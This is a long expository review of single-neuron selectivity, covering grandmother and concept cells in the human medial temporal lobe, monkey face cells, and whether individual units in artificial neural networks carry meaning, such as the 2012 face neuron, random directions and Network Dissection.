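Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested the assumption that units share the same sparseness. They used counts that Mormann and colleagues published in 2008 from sessions with an average of 97 pictures. The counts show how many units in each of four regions of the medial temporal lobe responded to no pictures, to one, to two and so on. They include 1,194 units from the hippocampus.

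| Pictures the unit responded to | Units observed | Expected with one shared sparseness (0.26%) | Expected with two populations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,019 | 925 | 1,019 |
| One | 113 | 236 | 114 |
| Two | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Three | 17 | 2.5 | 17 |
| Four or more | 15 | 0.2 | 19 |

No single sparseness can match these counts. A value low enough to leave 1,019 units silent would produce almost no units with three or more responses, and a value high enough to produce them would leave too few silent. Chi-squared, the usual measure of misfit, was about 510, whereas it should be around 4 if the one-sparseness model is right.

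The model with two populations fits well, with a chi-squared of 2.3 where about 2 is expected. In this model, 7% of the cells respond to 2.6% of stimuli, and the other 93% respond to about 0.1%. (The paper's table of fits lists 6% and 94%; the expected counts above are based on 6.5%.) Magyar and Collins also tried a version in which the larger population never responds to anything. It predicted too few units with exactly one response, so at least some of the nearly silent cells must respond occasionally.

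Experimenters naturally describe the cells that respond, which makes the hippocampus look less selective than it would if they counted every recorded unit. A cell from the small population has a 92% chance of responding to at least one of 97 pictures, compared with 9% for a cell from the large population. The small population therefore supplies about 41% of the responsive units, six times its share of all units. The 175 responsive units responded to 1.8% of the pictures on average, about seven times the 0.26% average across all 1,194 units.

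The selective cells in such a report look more selective than they are. If a cell responds to 0.1% of concepts and at least one of 97 pictures excites it, there is a 95% chance that exactly one does. But that cell would still respond to 20 out of 20,000 concepts. A cell from the other population, with a response rate of 2.6%, would respond to 520.

Correcting for multi-units, which respond whenever any of their neurons does, lowers these numbers. When Magyar and Collins assumed that about a third of the units were single neurons and the rest were pairs, the sparseness of the large population fell to 0.06%, or 12 concepts out of 20,000. Accounting for neurons that never fired during the recording would lower it further, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

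The earlier paper *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, by Collins and Jin, relied heavily on those undetected neurons to argue that the 2005 recordings are compatible with grandmother cells. Their version of the two-population model implied that the sparser cells could represent at most about 4,200 categories, with one category per cell. They then estimated that there were about 30 neurons in range of the electrodes for every one detected, which raised the number to around 100,000, more than enough for everyone a person knows. This shows that the hypothesis is possible, but it assumes that neurons nobody has observed responding are grandmother cells whose concepts never came up. Collins and Jin also mistook the 51 units that had passed the 2005 invariance test for units that had responded to a single picture. The counts in the 2014 paper don't have that problem,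 and they support the division into two populations, but they don't establish how many concepts each cell responds to.

The fit is good in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, weaker in the amygdala and poor in the parahippocampal cortex. Several populations with similar sparseness would fit about as well as one, so we can safely conclude only that a few cells respond to a few per cent of the pictures and most respond to far fewer. Which population a cell belongs to may also depend on the stimuli. A cell that hardly ever responds to famous people might respond readily to tunes.

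The step from sparseness to the number of concepts is uncertain too, because a picture may bring several things to mind. Magyar and Collins relate the quantities as follows:

sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total concepts stored.

They think Biederman's range is far too low, since people can remember thousands of pictures seen in one day, and they use one million stored concepts as an illustration. With a sparseness of 0.06%, the product in the brackets is 600. Each picture might activate one concept while each cell responds to 600, or each cell might respond to one concept while each picture activates 600, including memories of particular events. In the second case, the Jennifer Aniston cell could stand for one remembered episode of *Friends*, and counting responses would not reveal the difference.

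### An estimate of 26%

Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, recorded 432 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala and found that each neuron encoded 26% of the objects on average, nearly fifty times the figure from Waydo and colleagues. In the hippocampus, 28% of neurons encoded several objects and 18% encoded just one. In the amygdala, the shares were 30% and 19%. If a person recognises 20,000 things, a neuron that encoded 26% of them would encode about 5,200.

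Neither poor separation of neurons nor the choice of pictures explains the gap. Valdez and colleagues used well-isolated neurons, and the many multi-units in the 2005 study should have raised its figure. The 2005 study also used pictures chosen to suit each patient, which should have produced more responses.

The viewing conditions may matter more. In the 2005 study, patients indicated whether each picture showed a face, and they saw every picture six times in the screening session. Valdez and colleagues suspected that repeated viewing makes neurons more selective, so they had patients discriminate objects in a single session that was closer to ordinary viewing. Repetition would need a very large effect to reduce 26% to less than 1%. Comparing the two experiments cannot isolate that effect because they used different patients, pictures and tasks. Recording the same neurons from the first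 showing of a picture to the last would test it better.

The response criterion, which was strict in 2005, could account for much of the rest. Lowering the threshold from five standard deviations to three only roughly doubled the estimate of Waydo and colleagues. But a measure that registers smaller differences in firing can produce a far higher number from the same cell. Rolls and Treves, for example, use the square of a neuron's mean firing rate divided by the mean of its squared rates. Suppose a cell fires ten spikes per second to one picture in a thousand. To the other pictures it averages one spike per second, with a standard deviation of 1.4 between pictures. Its sparseness is 0.1% if measured with a threshold set well above that background, but 33% by the Rolls and Treves measure, almost entirely because of the weak background firing. If "encoded" in the 2015 experiment includes small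 but reliable changes in firing, the results of both experiments could be correct for the same kind of cell.

### The dispute over grandmother cells

In 2009, Bowers argued in *Psychological Review* that recordings like these make grandmother cells biologically plausible. The journal published two replies the following year. The disagreement was partly about what the cells do, but more about what should count as a grandmother cell.

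Bowers disputed the figure of 50 to 150 concepts, suggesting that the stimuli in question might all be pictures of one person. Plaut and McClelland answered that *a* measures the share of distinct things, not of photographs. If a cell with a sparseness of at least 0.2% responded to only one concept, the patient could have at most 500 concepts in total, which they considered far too few. They were right about what the estimate means, but 500 is too few only if the cells represent everything the patient knows. It would be about right if the cells track only the few hundred things currently of interest to the memory system, as Waydo and colleagues had allowed.

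Plaut and McClelland also questioned how much we can infer from one selective cell. In a 1992 experiment on monkeys, one of 850 neurons responded strongly to only one of 27 faces, and weakly to another. That neuron might also have responded to some faces that the experimenters didn't show, and a defender of grandmother cells can use those same faces to explain what the other 849 neurons are for.

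How strongly a cell responds to other things is also a factual question. Bowers allows a grandmother cell to respond to similar things, as long as it responds most strongly to its own concept and recognition requires its firing to pass a threshold. The cell that fired strongly to Oprah Winfrey and weakly to Whoopi Goldberg fits this description. A cell that responds equally to two associated people does not fit it, and such equal responses are common among concept cells known to respond to more than one concept.

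The argument about tulips and toast, by contrast, concerns what "one thing" means. Plaut and McClelland considered the slice of toast that Bowers might have eaten on 28 February 2009. He had never seen that slice before, so he cannot have had a cell devoted to recognising it. A cell for toast in general would work, but toast varies in its bread, browning and topping, and any cell will respond the same way despite some difference that matters on some occasion. If every past slice had its own cell, recognising the next slice would take many cells together, and the code would no longer be local. They made the same point about a tulip on McClelland's dining table.

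Bowers replied that the tulip needs its own cell only if McClelland can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell is enough, and cells at lower levels of the visual system may supply the detail. This answers the objection that the brain would need a cell for every object ever seen. It also means that we can't tell whether a cell has one concept or several until we know which things the person or animal treats as different. Even sympathisers disagree about what counts as one concept. A reader who signs as Max commented under Bowers's post that a grandmother is an individual, not a category, so a cell for any category, however narrow, is not a grandmother cell.

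In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) argued that distributed, local and grandmother-cell codes lie on one continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data, so researchers should measure sparseness instead of debating labels. They expected codes to be distributed in early sensory areas and sparser in higher ones. Measuring sparseness makes the factual part of the dispute easier to state, but it doesn't show whether the concepts a cell responds to are related. A cell that responds to twenty concepts from one television series is as sparse as a cell that responds to twenty unrelated concepts. Collins and Jin would accept only the first as similar to a grandmother cell, because they require the things that activate it to be related.

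In *A theory of the brain*, Roy (2012) defined a local unit as one whose activity has meaning on its own, without reference to other units. He found local units by this definition throughout the brain, and a year later he extended the claim to grandmother cells. The sparseness estimates suggest how much meaning a single cell's activity could have. If a cell responds to 20 equally common concepts out of 20,000, an observer who sees it fire can rule out 99.9% of the possibilities, but a guess at any one of the remaining 20 will be right only 5% of the time. Whether the cell's activity then has meaning on its own depends on how specific a meaning has to be.

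In 2019, Barwich judged that the idea of grandmother cells had never succeeded, and that showing such cells to be possible, as Bowers had tried to do, was too weak a standard. She also noted that Quian Quiroga does not regard the cells he studied as grandmother cells in the original sense. In a 2020 commentary on her article, Roy denied that the idea had failed, though he did not object to studying failed ideas in science.

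## Face cells and the visual-feature explanation

The number of concepts a cell responds to depends on how researchers sort the stimuli into concepts. A cell that fires to faces, clocks and oranges may be responding to one visual feature they share, such as a round outline, rather than to three unrelated concepts. A cell that fires only to faces may also be responding to a visual feature, because faces have many features in common. Neuroscientists have examined this problem most closely in monkeys' face cells, which respond more strongly to faces than to other objects.

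### The first face cells

In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trace the discovery of face cells to recordings by Charles Gross and colleagues in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. The cells responded more strongly to faces than to hands or faces without eyes. In 1984, Desimone, Albright and colleagues tested cells in the same region with bars and edges and with models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces. Most cells did not behave like detectors of complex objects, but one group responded selectively to faces. Their responses depended on the arrangement of facial features and persisted when the face changed size or position.

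In 2006, Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues used brain scans to find a small area that was more active when monkeys saw faces, then recorded from single cells there. They called the area "a cortical region consisting entirely of face-selective cells". Researchers now know of several such face patches. In a later recording from the middle patch, 94% of 286 cells were face-selective when tested with 16 faces, 64 other objects and 16 scrambled patterns.

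The usual score for such cells subtracts the background rate, then compares the mean responses to faces and to other objects with the same formula as CCMAS. Because it averages over objects, it too can hide strong responses to a few of them. Face cells respond moderately to clocks and round fruit. Cells in the rearmost face patch often score highly, yet a single eye inside the outline of a face drives nearly all of them. Comparing faces with other categories cannot show whether a cell detects faces or eyes, because almost all the faces in the test, and almost none of the other objects, have eyes.

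### Axes in face space

One way to separate features from labels is to vary the features in small steps. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance. A face is then a point in a 50-dimensional space. They found that a face cell's firing rate depends on how far the face lies along one line through this space, the cell's preferred axis. If **f** is the list of features and **c** gives the cell's weight for each one, the response is, up to a constant,

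*r* = **c** · **f** = *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + … + *c*₅₀*f*₅₀.

Suppose there were only two features, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. A face at (5, 0) would produce a response of 3, and so would a distant face at (−3, 6), because −1.8 + 4.8 = 3. With 50 features, faces can vary in 49 independent directions without changing the cell's response. Chang and Tsao tested this by constructing faces that looked drastically different but lay at the same point on a cell's axis, and the cell fired identically to them. In Medical Xpress (2017), Tsao described each cell as "blind to other features".

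No single cell in this scheme stands for one individual, but many cells together can identify one. The researchers used the activity of 205 neurons to reconstruct the faces that a monkey had seen. The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces* shows the original and reconstructed faces side by side. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* describes an experiment in which researchers swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between photorealistic monkeys. Neurons in two anterior patches responded mainly to individual parts and hardly at all to particular combinations of parts.

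These experiments explain how the cells distinguish one face from another. They provide less evidence about why the cells respond more to faces than to objects such as chairs, because the features describe only differences among faces.

### Images evolved to drive a cell

In 2019, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues introduced XDream, an algorithm for finding the image that makes a cell fire most, without assuming what that image shows. It starts with noise images from a generative network. A monkey views them, and the cell's firing rate serves as each image's score. A genetic algorithm keeps the highest-scoring images, varies them and repeats the process. The network can produce many kinds of images, including ones that don't resemble any real object.

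One face cell in Bardon and colleagues' study fired 26 spikes per second above background to human faces and 18 to monkey faces. Other objects lowered its firing slightly below background. Images evolved for this cell raised its firing to 64. But across face cells, evolved images were about as effective at driving firing as photographs of faces.

Bardon and colleagues then asked people what the images looked like. They compared 39 images from face cells with a selectivity score above 0.5 with 47 images from cells that responded less to faces than to other objects. If faces and other objects both raise a cell's firing, a score above 0.5 means that its average response to faces is at least three times as strong as its average response to other objects. Because the generator cannot produce realistic photographs, the researchers also had it imitate real photographs of faces. These "stylised"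 faces show how recognisable a face remains in the generator's style.

In three of the six experiments, people said whether an image contained a face, rated its "faceness" from 1 to 5, and clicked where they thought the mouth was. The last column below gives the entropy of the clicks, which is 0 if everyone clicks in the same place and rises as the clicks spread out.

| Images | "There is a face" | Faceness, 1–5 | Spread of mouth clicks |
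| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Stylised faces | 84% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Evolved for non-face cells | 11% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The images from face cells looked slightly more like faces than the images from other cells, but much less like faces than the stylised photographs did. When people chose among five categories, they picked "face" for 44% of the images from face cells, 27% of the images from other cells and 97% of face photographs. When they could use any word, "monkey" was the most common description of the images from face cells, at 14%, and "face" accounted for only 4%.

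People rated photographs of monkey faces at about 3 or more for faceness, about twice the rating of the evolved images, so the evolved images did not look like ordinary monkey faces either. This comparison matters because the cells were in monkeys and the judges were human, and the popularity of "monkey" suggests that a monkey might see a face where a person does not.

Face cells' firing increases with faceness to some extent. Across 131 ordinary pictures, the average correlation between a face cell's firing and people's faceness ratings was 0.44, compared with −0.07 for the non-face cells. But the evolved images received low faceness ratings and produced some of the highest firing rates. Bardon and colleagues conclude that the cells respond to visual features that are common in faces but not exclusive to them.

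Requiring a cell that represents the category of faces to respond only to faces is a demanding standard. A search through millions of possible images can find a flaw in almost any detector, even one with high precision on everything a monkey normally sees. The evolved images therefore count against the strong claim that a face cell responds only to faces. They don't show whether the brain uses the cells to detect faces. Bardon and colleagues point out that testing this requires changing the cells' activity.

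### Predicting face preference from other objects

In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) recorded responses in and around face patches to hundreds of objects. They found that a cell's graded responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. If a face cell contained something like a template for faces, its weak responses to cups and chairs would reveal little about that preference. Features from a network trained to recognise objects in general explained the relationship, but colour and simple shape did not. On this account, a face cell's response depends on where an object lies along an axis in a space of all objects, and faces happen to lie far along that axis.

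In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that this holds for only the first part of the response. They showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and described every picture with 60 features from AlexNet, an object-recognition network. For each of 151 cells in one face patch, they calculated one preferred axis from its responses to faces and another from its responses to the other objects. If a cell has a single axis for everything, the two axes should match.

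The face and object axes did not match. The object axes mostly pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in many directions. Across cells, the weights for the most important feature on the two axes had a correlation of only 0.16. The method did not create this mismatch, because the same analysis gave correlated results for units in AlexNet, which have a single axis by construction.

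Analyzing the responses in 20-millisecond windows explained this. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the face and object axes were aligned. The face axes then changed in less than 20 milliseconds, while the object axes stayed the same. In 62% of cells, the face axes reversed direction along the two main dimensions. The cells also became sensitive to finer differences between faces, such as the distance between the eyes.

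So a face cell's early spikes indicate roughly how face-like a picture is, and its later spikes help indicate which face it is. Counting all the spikes together mixes the two. Shi and colleagues think this resolves the debate, because the code starts out general and becomes specific to faces. The strength of the response does not trigger the change, since headless animal bodies drove the cells harder than some faces did but did not produce it. The change was reliable for human and monkey faces, variable for dog faces and weaker for objects in which people see illusory faces. The change is close to a response to the category of faces, though the trigger could still be a set of visual features that dogs' faces only partly share.

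Other experiments give conflicting results about which features matter. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that cells in two monkeys responded more to the part of a picture where an object covered a face than to parts with no face. The eyes and mouths were hidden, so the rest of the scene must have contributed to the response. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, a study of eight monkeys, instead attributes the cells' responses to face-like objects mainly to the objects' parts rather than their face-like arrangement. In people, *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* reports that only 162 of 753 face-selective recording sites (21.5%) also responded selectively to face-like objects. Each site picks up activity from many neurons, but the result suggests that seeing a face in an object does not activate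 most of the sites that respond to real faces.

### Feature regions in the human medial temporal lobe

Concept cells are further from the eyes than face cells, so we might expect visual features to matter less to them. Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, using 500 pictures from 50 categories, such as cars, frogs and bread. Fifteen patients viewed the pictures one at a time and pressed a button when one repeated. The researchers analysed the 874 neurons that fired more than 0.15 times per second on average.

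They first identified category-selective neurons, whose firing differed significantly between categories and reached at least 1.5 standard deviations above baseline for at least one category. Of the 874 neurons, 121 qualified. Thirty-nine of these responded to a single category, and the other 82 responded to an average of 5.4 categories.

The researchers then set the labels aside and built a map of visual features:

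1. They put each picture through ResNet, a network trained to recognise objects, and took the activity of its last convolutional layer as a description of the picture.
2. A method called t-SNE reduced these descriptions to two dimensions, placing similar pictures close together. Neither step used any neural data.
3. For each neuron, they marked every picture's position with the firing rate it produced, and smoothed the result into a continuous surface.
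4. They shuffled the firing rates among the pictures 1,000 times and rebuilt the surface each time. A point on the real surface counted if its value was higher than chance at the 1% level.
5. If enough of these points formed a connected area, that area was the neuron's tuning region.

The shuffling shows how high the surface would rise if the neuron responded to the same number of pictures regardless of their features. The test detects neurons whose effective pictures lie unusually close together. It found 89 such neurons (10.2%), whose regions contained an average of about 22 pictures from five or six categories. The researchers compared this with a chance rate of 5%, which would yield about 44 neurons, so up to half of the 89 could be false positives.

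Of the 82 neurons that responded to several categories, 45 responded to categories that lay together in one region of the map. Someone reading only the category names might think such a neuron responds to unrelated things, but the pictures resemble one another. The other 37 responded to categories in separate parts of the map. Faulty spike sorting is not an obvious explanation for the multiple responses, because these neurons' spikes were as well isolated as those of the single-category neurons.

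In the axis coding of face cells, the response keeps increasing as a stimulus moves further along an axis, whereas in region coding it falls when the stimulus moves out of the region in any direction. Only 3.2% of the 874 neurons met the criterion for axis coding, fewer than expected by chance. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, had reached the same conclusion for faces.

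A picture of apples from a second experiment, which used ten categories of 50 pictures each, separates the two explanations more directly. The picture was labelled "apple" but showed an indoor scene, and the network placed it among indoor scenes labelled "chair" instead of with the other apples. One neuron that responded to the chair pictures also responded to this one, but not to the other apples, so its firing followed the visual features rather than the label. However, this is only one picture and one neuron. Each picture also had only one label, so the room may have contained an unlabelled chair, in which case a neuron for the concept of chairs would have responded in the same way.

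### How much the features explain

The researchers' counts only partly support their suggestion that features largely explain the category responses. Of the 121 category-selective neurons, 56 had a tuning region and 65 did not. Of the 874 neurons, 720 (82%) were neither category-selective nor tuned to a region.

A region also has to predict responses to new pictures. For 22 neurons, the region from the second experiment contained pictures from the first. These pictures produced slightly stronger responses than pictures outside the region (by 0.16 standard deviations), but the difference was only just significant in a one-sided test.

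The regions were also not very stable. In a memory experiment with 1,162 neurons, 116 had a tuning region while patients learned pictures and 140 had one while they tried to recognise them. Thirty neurons had a region in both phases, compared with about 14 expected by chance, and the two regions mostly overlapped in only 16 of the 30. Pictures inside a neuron's region from the learning phase still produced somewhat stronger responses in the recognition phase, even when the pictures were new.

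The choice of feature space poses a deeper problem, because ResNet learned its features by sorting pictures into labelled categories, which makes pictures from one category cluster in its map. For the 39 neurons that responded to one category, the category explanation and the map explanation therefore make nearly the same predictions. The researchers obtained similar results with AlexNet and with other ways of reducing the dimensions, but AlexNet also learned from labelled categories.

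*Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* shows that whether sites in the medial temporal lobe appear to encode mainly visual or semantic features depends on the method of analysis. It compares visual features from a version of ResNet with semantic features from a language model, using the same 500 pictures and 285 recording sites in the medial temporal lobe that responded to pictures. One analysis tested whether pictures that were similar in a feature space produced similar activity. By this test, 31 sites encoded semantic features, significantly more than chance, while visual features reached significance only in the visual cortex. A second analysis predicted activity from a weighted sum of the features, and more sites in the medial temporal lobe encoded visual features (51) than semantic ones (38). The two sets of features are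 correlated, since things with similar meanings often look alike.

Researchers can build the space from brain activity instead of an artificial network. *A neural computational framework for face processing* (2025) does this with recordings from the visual cortex and reports that neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to regions of that space too. This makes it less likely that the regions are a product of ResNet, but the space still describes how the visual cortex responds to pictures of faces.

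Visual features cannot explain cells that also respond to a written name, such as the Halle Berry cell, but they could still explain the many concept cells that do not. Cao and colleagues deliberately used pictures with no personal meaning for the patients, whereas the concept-cell experiments relied on familiar people and places, so the neurons with feature regions may not be the same kind of cell as concept cells.

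### Descriptions in words

A label can name features instead of a category. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used language models to write labels of this kind for 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey's cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate one. For each neuron, they used a "digital twin", a network trained to predict its responses, to find the 15 pictures out of 1.2 million with the highest predicted response. Gemini 3.0 Pro described these pictures in detail and then summarised what they had in common. The researchers instructed the model to use concrete visual terms, such as a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight, instead of categories such as "eye".

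An image generator then produced new pictures from each summary. The researchers adjusted the position, size and rotation of each picture to suit the neuron and ran it through the digital twin. For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the best new picture had a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural pictures. Random pictures with the same adjustments passed that threshold for 8.8% of V4 neurons. The figures for V1 were 96.1% and 8.1%.

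Lad and colleagues also described what suppresses neurons that are active at rest. In V4, the best picture pushed 97.6% of these neurons below the 5th percentile, compared with 13.3% for random pictures. In V1, the best picture did so for only 56.6%, compared with 23.5% for random pictures, perhaps because it is hard to specify exact angles and spacings in words.

All these responses are the twins' predictions, because the monkeys never saw the new pictures. The team also kept only neurons that the twins predicted well, which excluded about half of those recorded in V4. The twins, the image generator and the language model learned from overlapping kinds of pictures, so some of the agreement may come from what the models share. But the random pictures did much worse on the same twins, which shows that the descriptions contain information about each modelled neuron, at least for pictures of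 this kind.

The score uses only the best picture, so it shows that a description can lead to at least one very effective picture, but not how many others matching the description fail. It also does not measure precision, since a neuron may respond just as strongly to pictures that the description leaves out. For one V4 neuron, the top pictures showed eye-like shapes, and the generated pictures showed round, glossy shapes against skin-like backgrounds. The generated pictures drove the modelled neuron strongly, but they could not show whether it responds to eyes or to glossy spheres. Distinguishing the two would require testing it with pictures of marbles and of eyes without the shine.

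## The cat and face neurons of 2012, and the comparison with random directions

Monkeys develop face cells although nobody labels faces for them. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues asked whether an artificial network could also develop a unit for faces from unlabelled pictures. They said "grandmother neurons" inspired the work and cited the early face cells and the 2005 concept-cell experiment. They argued that success would mean a baby could in principle learn to group faces by seeing many of them, without guidance or reward.

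The training images were single frames, each 200 by 200 pixels, from 10 million YouTube videos. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input from its own internal activity. A penalty during training favoured having little of the network active at once. The network had nine layers and a billion connections, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

### How the researchers chose and scored the face neuron

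The test set had 37,000 images: 13,026 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs cropped around faces, and 23,974 random images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures of objects. For each neuron, the researchers set 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activity. At each threshold, they counted activity above it as "face" and activity below it as "no face", and they kept the threshold with the highest accuracy. The best neuron in the network classified 81.7% of the images correctly.

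They repeated the procedure for human bodies and cat faces, with the same proportion of positive images.

| What the researchers scored | Faces | Bodies | Cat faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron in the same network before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best neuron in a one-layer network | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best result from three other learning methods | 72.5% | 71.2% | 68.5% |
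| Best neuron after training without faces | 72.5% | – | – |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron in the full network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

(Some of the cat and body figures differ by up to 0.6 percentage points between parts of the paper.)

A neuron that carries no information can score 64.8%, because nearly two thirds of the images are not faces. The cat neuron scored 74.8%, only ten points higher. The one-layer result shows that the full network's score depends on its depth.

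The researchers used linear filters to test whether simple template matching would be enough. Each filter was a random picture from the training set, compared with every test image pixel by pixel. The best filter reached 74.0% on faces, achieving more than half of the face neuron's gain over always answering "no". Filters did much worse on bodies and cats. The trained neurons beat the best filter by 7 to 9 points on all three concepts, which suggests that the face neuron scored highest mainly because the face test was easier.

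The researchers also ran a standard face detector over the training frames, removed every frame in which it found a face, and trained the network again. The best neuron in the retrained network scored 72.5%, slightly below the best template. The original face neuron's advantage therefore came from training on frames with faces, not from features the network would learn from any pictures. But removing those frames would also have removed most of the hair, shoulders and clothing that appear with faces, so this control doesn't show that the advantage came from the faces themselves.

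Le and colleagues chose the neuron and its threshold on the same images they used for the final score. This inflates the score, but luck explains little of it. With 37,000 images, the accuracy of one neuron at a fixed threshold has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and even the luckiest of a million equally good and independent candidates would gain only about one point. The untrained network is a direct check, because the researchers picked its best neuron in the same way and it reached only 67.0%.

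A more serious problem is that the faces and the other pictures came from different collections. The search would favour any neuron that responded differently to the two collections, whether because of the faces or something else, such as the framing. Adding more images from the same collections would not help. The body test avoids this problem because its positive and negative images came from one set of black-and-white pictures. The best neuron in that test still beat the best template by 8.6 points. The ImageNet pictures could also have lowered the face score, because some probably include people, and a response to one of their faces would count as a false alarm.

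The researchers also tested the neuron's invariance with ten pictures of faces, which they shifted and rescaled, and ten more sequences of faces turning in depth. Its average response remained strong. Ten faces is a small sample, though, and an average can hide individual faces that the neuron misses. The researchers didn't test whether the network uses the neuron. They used the trained network as the starting point for an object classifier, which improved its accuracy on 22,000 categories from 13.6% to 15.8%, but this involved all the neurons and further training of the whole network.

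### Precision when faces are rare

The published accuracy combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and Le and colleagues did not report the two separately. Assume, for illustration, that the neuron was right 81.7% of the time on faces and non-faces alike. Its hit rate is then 81.7% and its false-alarm rate 18.3%. Faces make up 35.2% of the test set, so its precision there is

0.817 × 0.352 / (0.817 × 0.352 + 0.183 × 0.648) ≈ 71%.

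If only 3% of images showed faces, the same neuron's precision would be about 12%, meaning that seven out of eight of its responses would be to something else. The 3% figure is a rough guide to the YouTube frames. The face detector found faces in less than 3% of 100,000 small patches from them, but the share of whole frames containing a face may well be higher.

Other combinations of misses and false alarms would give the same accuracy. The neuron might miss 52% of the faces and have no false alarms, and its precision would then be 100% at any base rate. Or it might catch every face and respond to 28% of the other images, and its precision would then be about 10% when 3% of images show faces. The paper's histograms show that faces tended to produce activity above zero and other images activity below zero. A user who expected few faces could also set a higher threshold, which would reduce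 false alarms but miss more faces.

### The challenge from random directions

Le and colleagues also looked at the 48 test images that excited the face neuron most. They then used activation maximisation, which generates an input that makes a unit respond as strongly as possible. They took both results as confirmation that the neuron had learned the concept of faces.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues challenged the use of the images that most activate a unit as evidence that the unit is meaningful. For an image *x*, the activity of a layer is a list of numbers, φ(*x*). The activity of one unit is φ(*x*) · **e**, where **e** has a 1 in that unit's place and 0 everywhere else. Szegedy and colleagues replaced **e** with a random direction, **v**, which is a list of random weights, and looked for the images with the highest φ(*x*) · **v**.

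The top images for random directions looked as coherent as those for single units. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Random directions in AlexNet also gave coherent sets of images. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activity as a whole, and that its individual units have no special status.

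If they were right, many arbitrary mixtures of neurons would look as meaningful as the face neuron. But they judged the images by eye, without independent raters, and published only a few rows of examples. They did not report how often each kind of direction looked coherent. They used the 2012 YouTube network only to study adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes that cause misclassification. Le and colleagues compared their neuron with random templates but not with random directions in its own layer. Neither paper shows whether the best of many random directions would have matched the face neuron's 81.7%.

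An example shows how a mixture of units can have coherent top images without detecting one concept. Suppose one unit responds only to cats, with activities from 5 to 12, and another only to cars, with activities from 5 to 10. The sum of their activities exceeds 10 only for cats, so its top images are all cats, just as a cat detector's would be. But any threshold low enough to catch every cat also catches every car. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that top images do not explain what happens on the other inputs.

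### Rotating a layer's axes

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested the claim over a whole dataset. If most directions in a layer are meaningful, replacing its units with random directions should leave about as many meaningful directions as before. The number should fall if training produces units that are unusually well aligned with concepts.

Bau and colleagues (2017) studied the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activity, which replaced the channels with 256 mixtures of them, at right angles to one another. They counted how many different concepts matched at least one channel or mixture at their 0.04 threshold. The rotation cut this number by 80%, and the number fell gradually when they rotated the layer gradually.

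The rotation removes no information. If the next layer first reverses it, the network gives the same answers as before. Zhou, Bau and colleagues showed in a longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), that a network can also learn to work with the rotated activity. When they froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones from scratch, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

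Zhou and colleagues also found examples that help explain why Szegedy and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. For the concept "head", the top images for the best rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction matched heads less well over the whole dataset. The same thing happens in the example of the cats and cars.

A fifth of the concepts still had a match after the rotation, so passing the 0.04 threshold does not by itself distinguish a unit from a random direction. The rotation test can only find concepts on the researchers' list, and it counts each concept once, so the number can fall either because fewer channels match any concept or because more channels match the same one. Training a network with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activity, also substantially reduced the number of concepts with a matching unit, while accuracy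 stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the technique makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns.

### Why individual units might be special

In a network that only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, individual units could not be special. The next layer's weights could reverse any rotation of a layer's activity, so infinitely many sets of units would produce the same output. Real networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Whether a number is negative depends on the axes, so rotating the activity before this step changes which information the network loses.

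In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) rotated a network's activity before the nonlinear step. They then froze the rotated layers and retrained the later ones, but the network did about as badly as if the frozen layers had never been trained. Zhou and colleagues had rotated the activity after the nonlinear step, which explains why their network recovered almost fully. The axes therefore matter to how the network computes a layer's output, but much less to what later layers can learn from that output.

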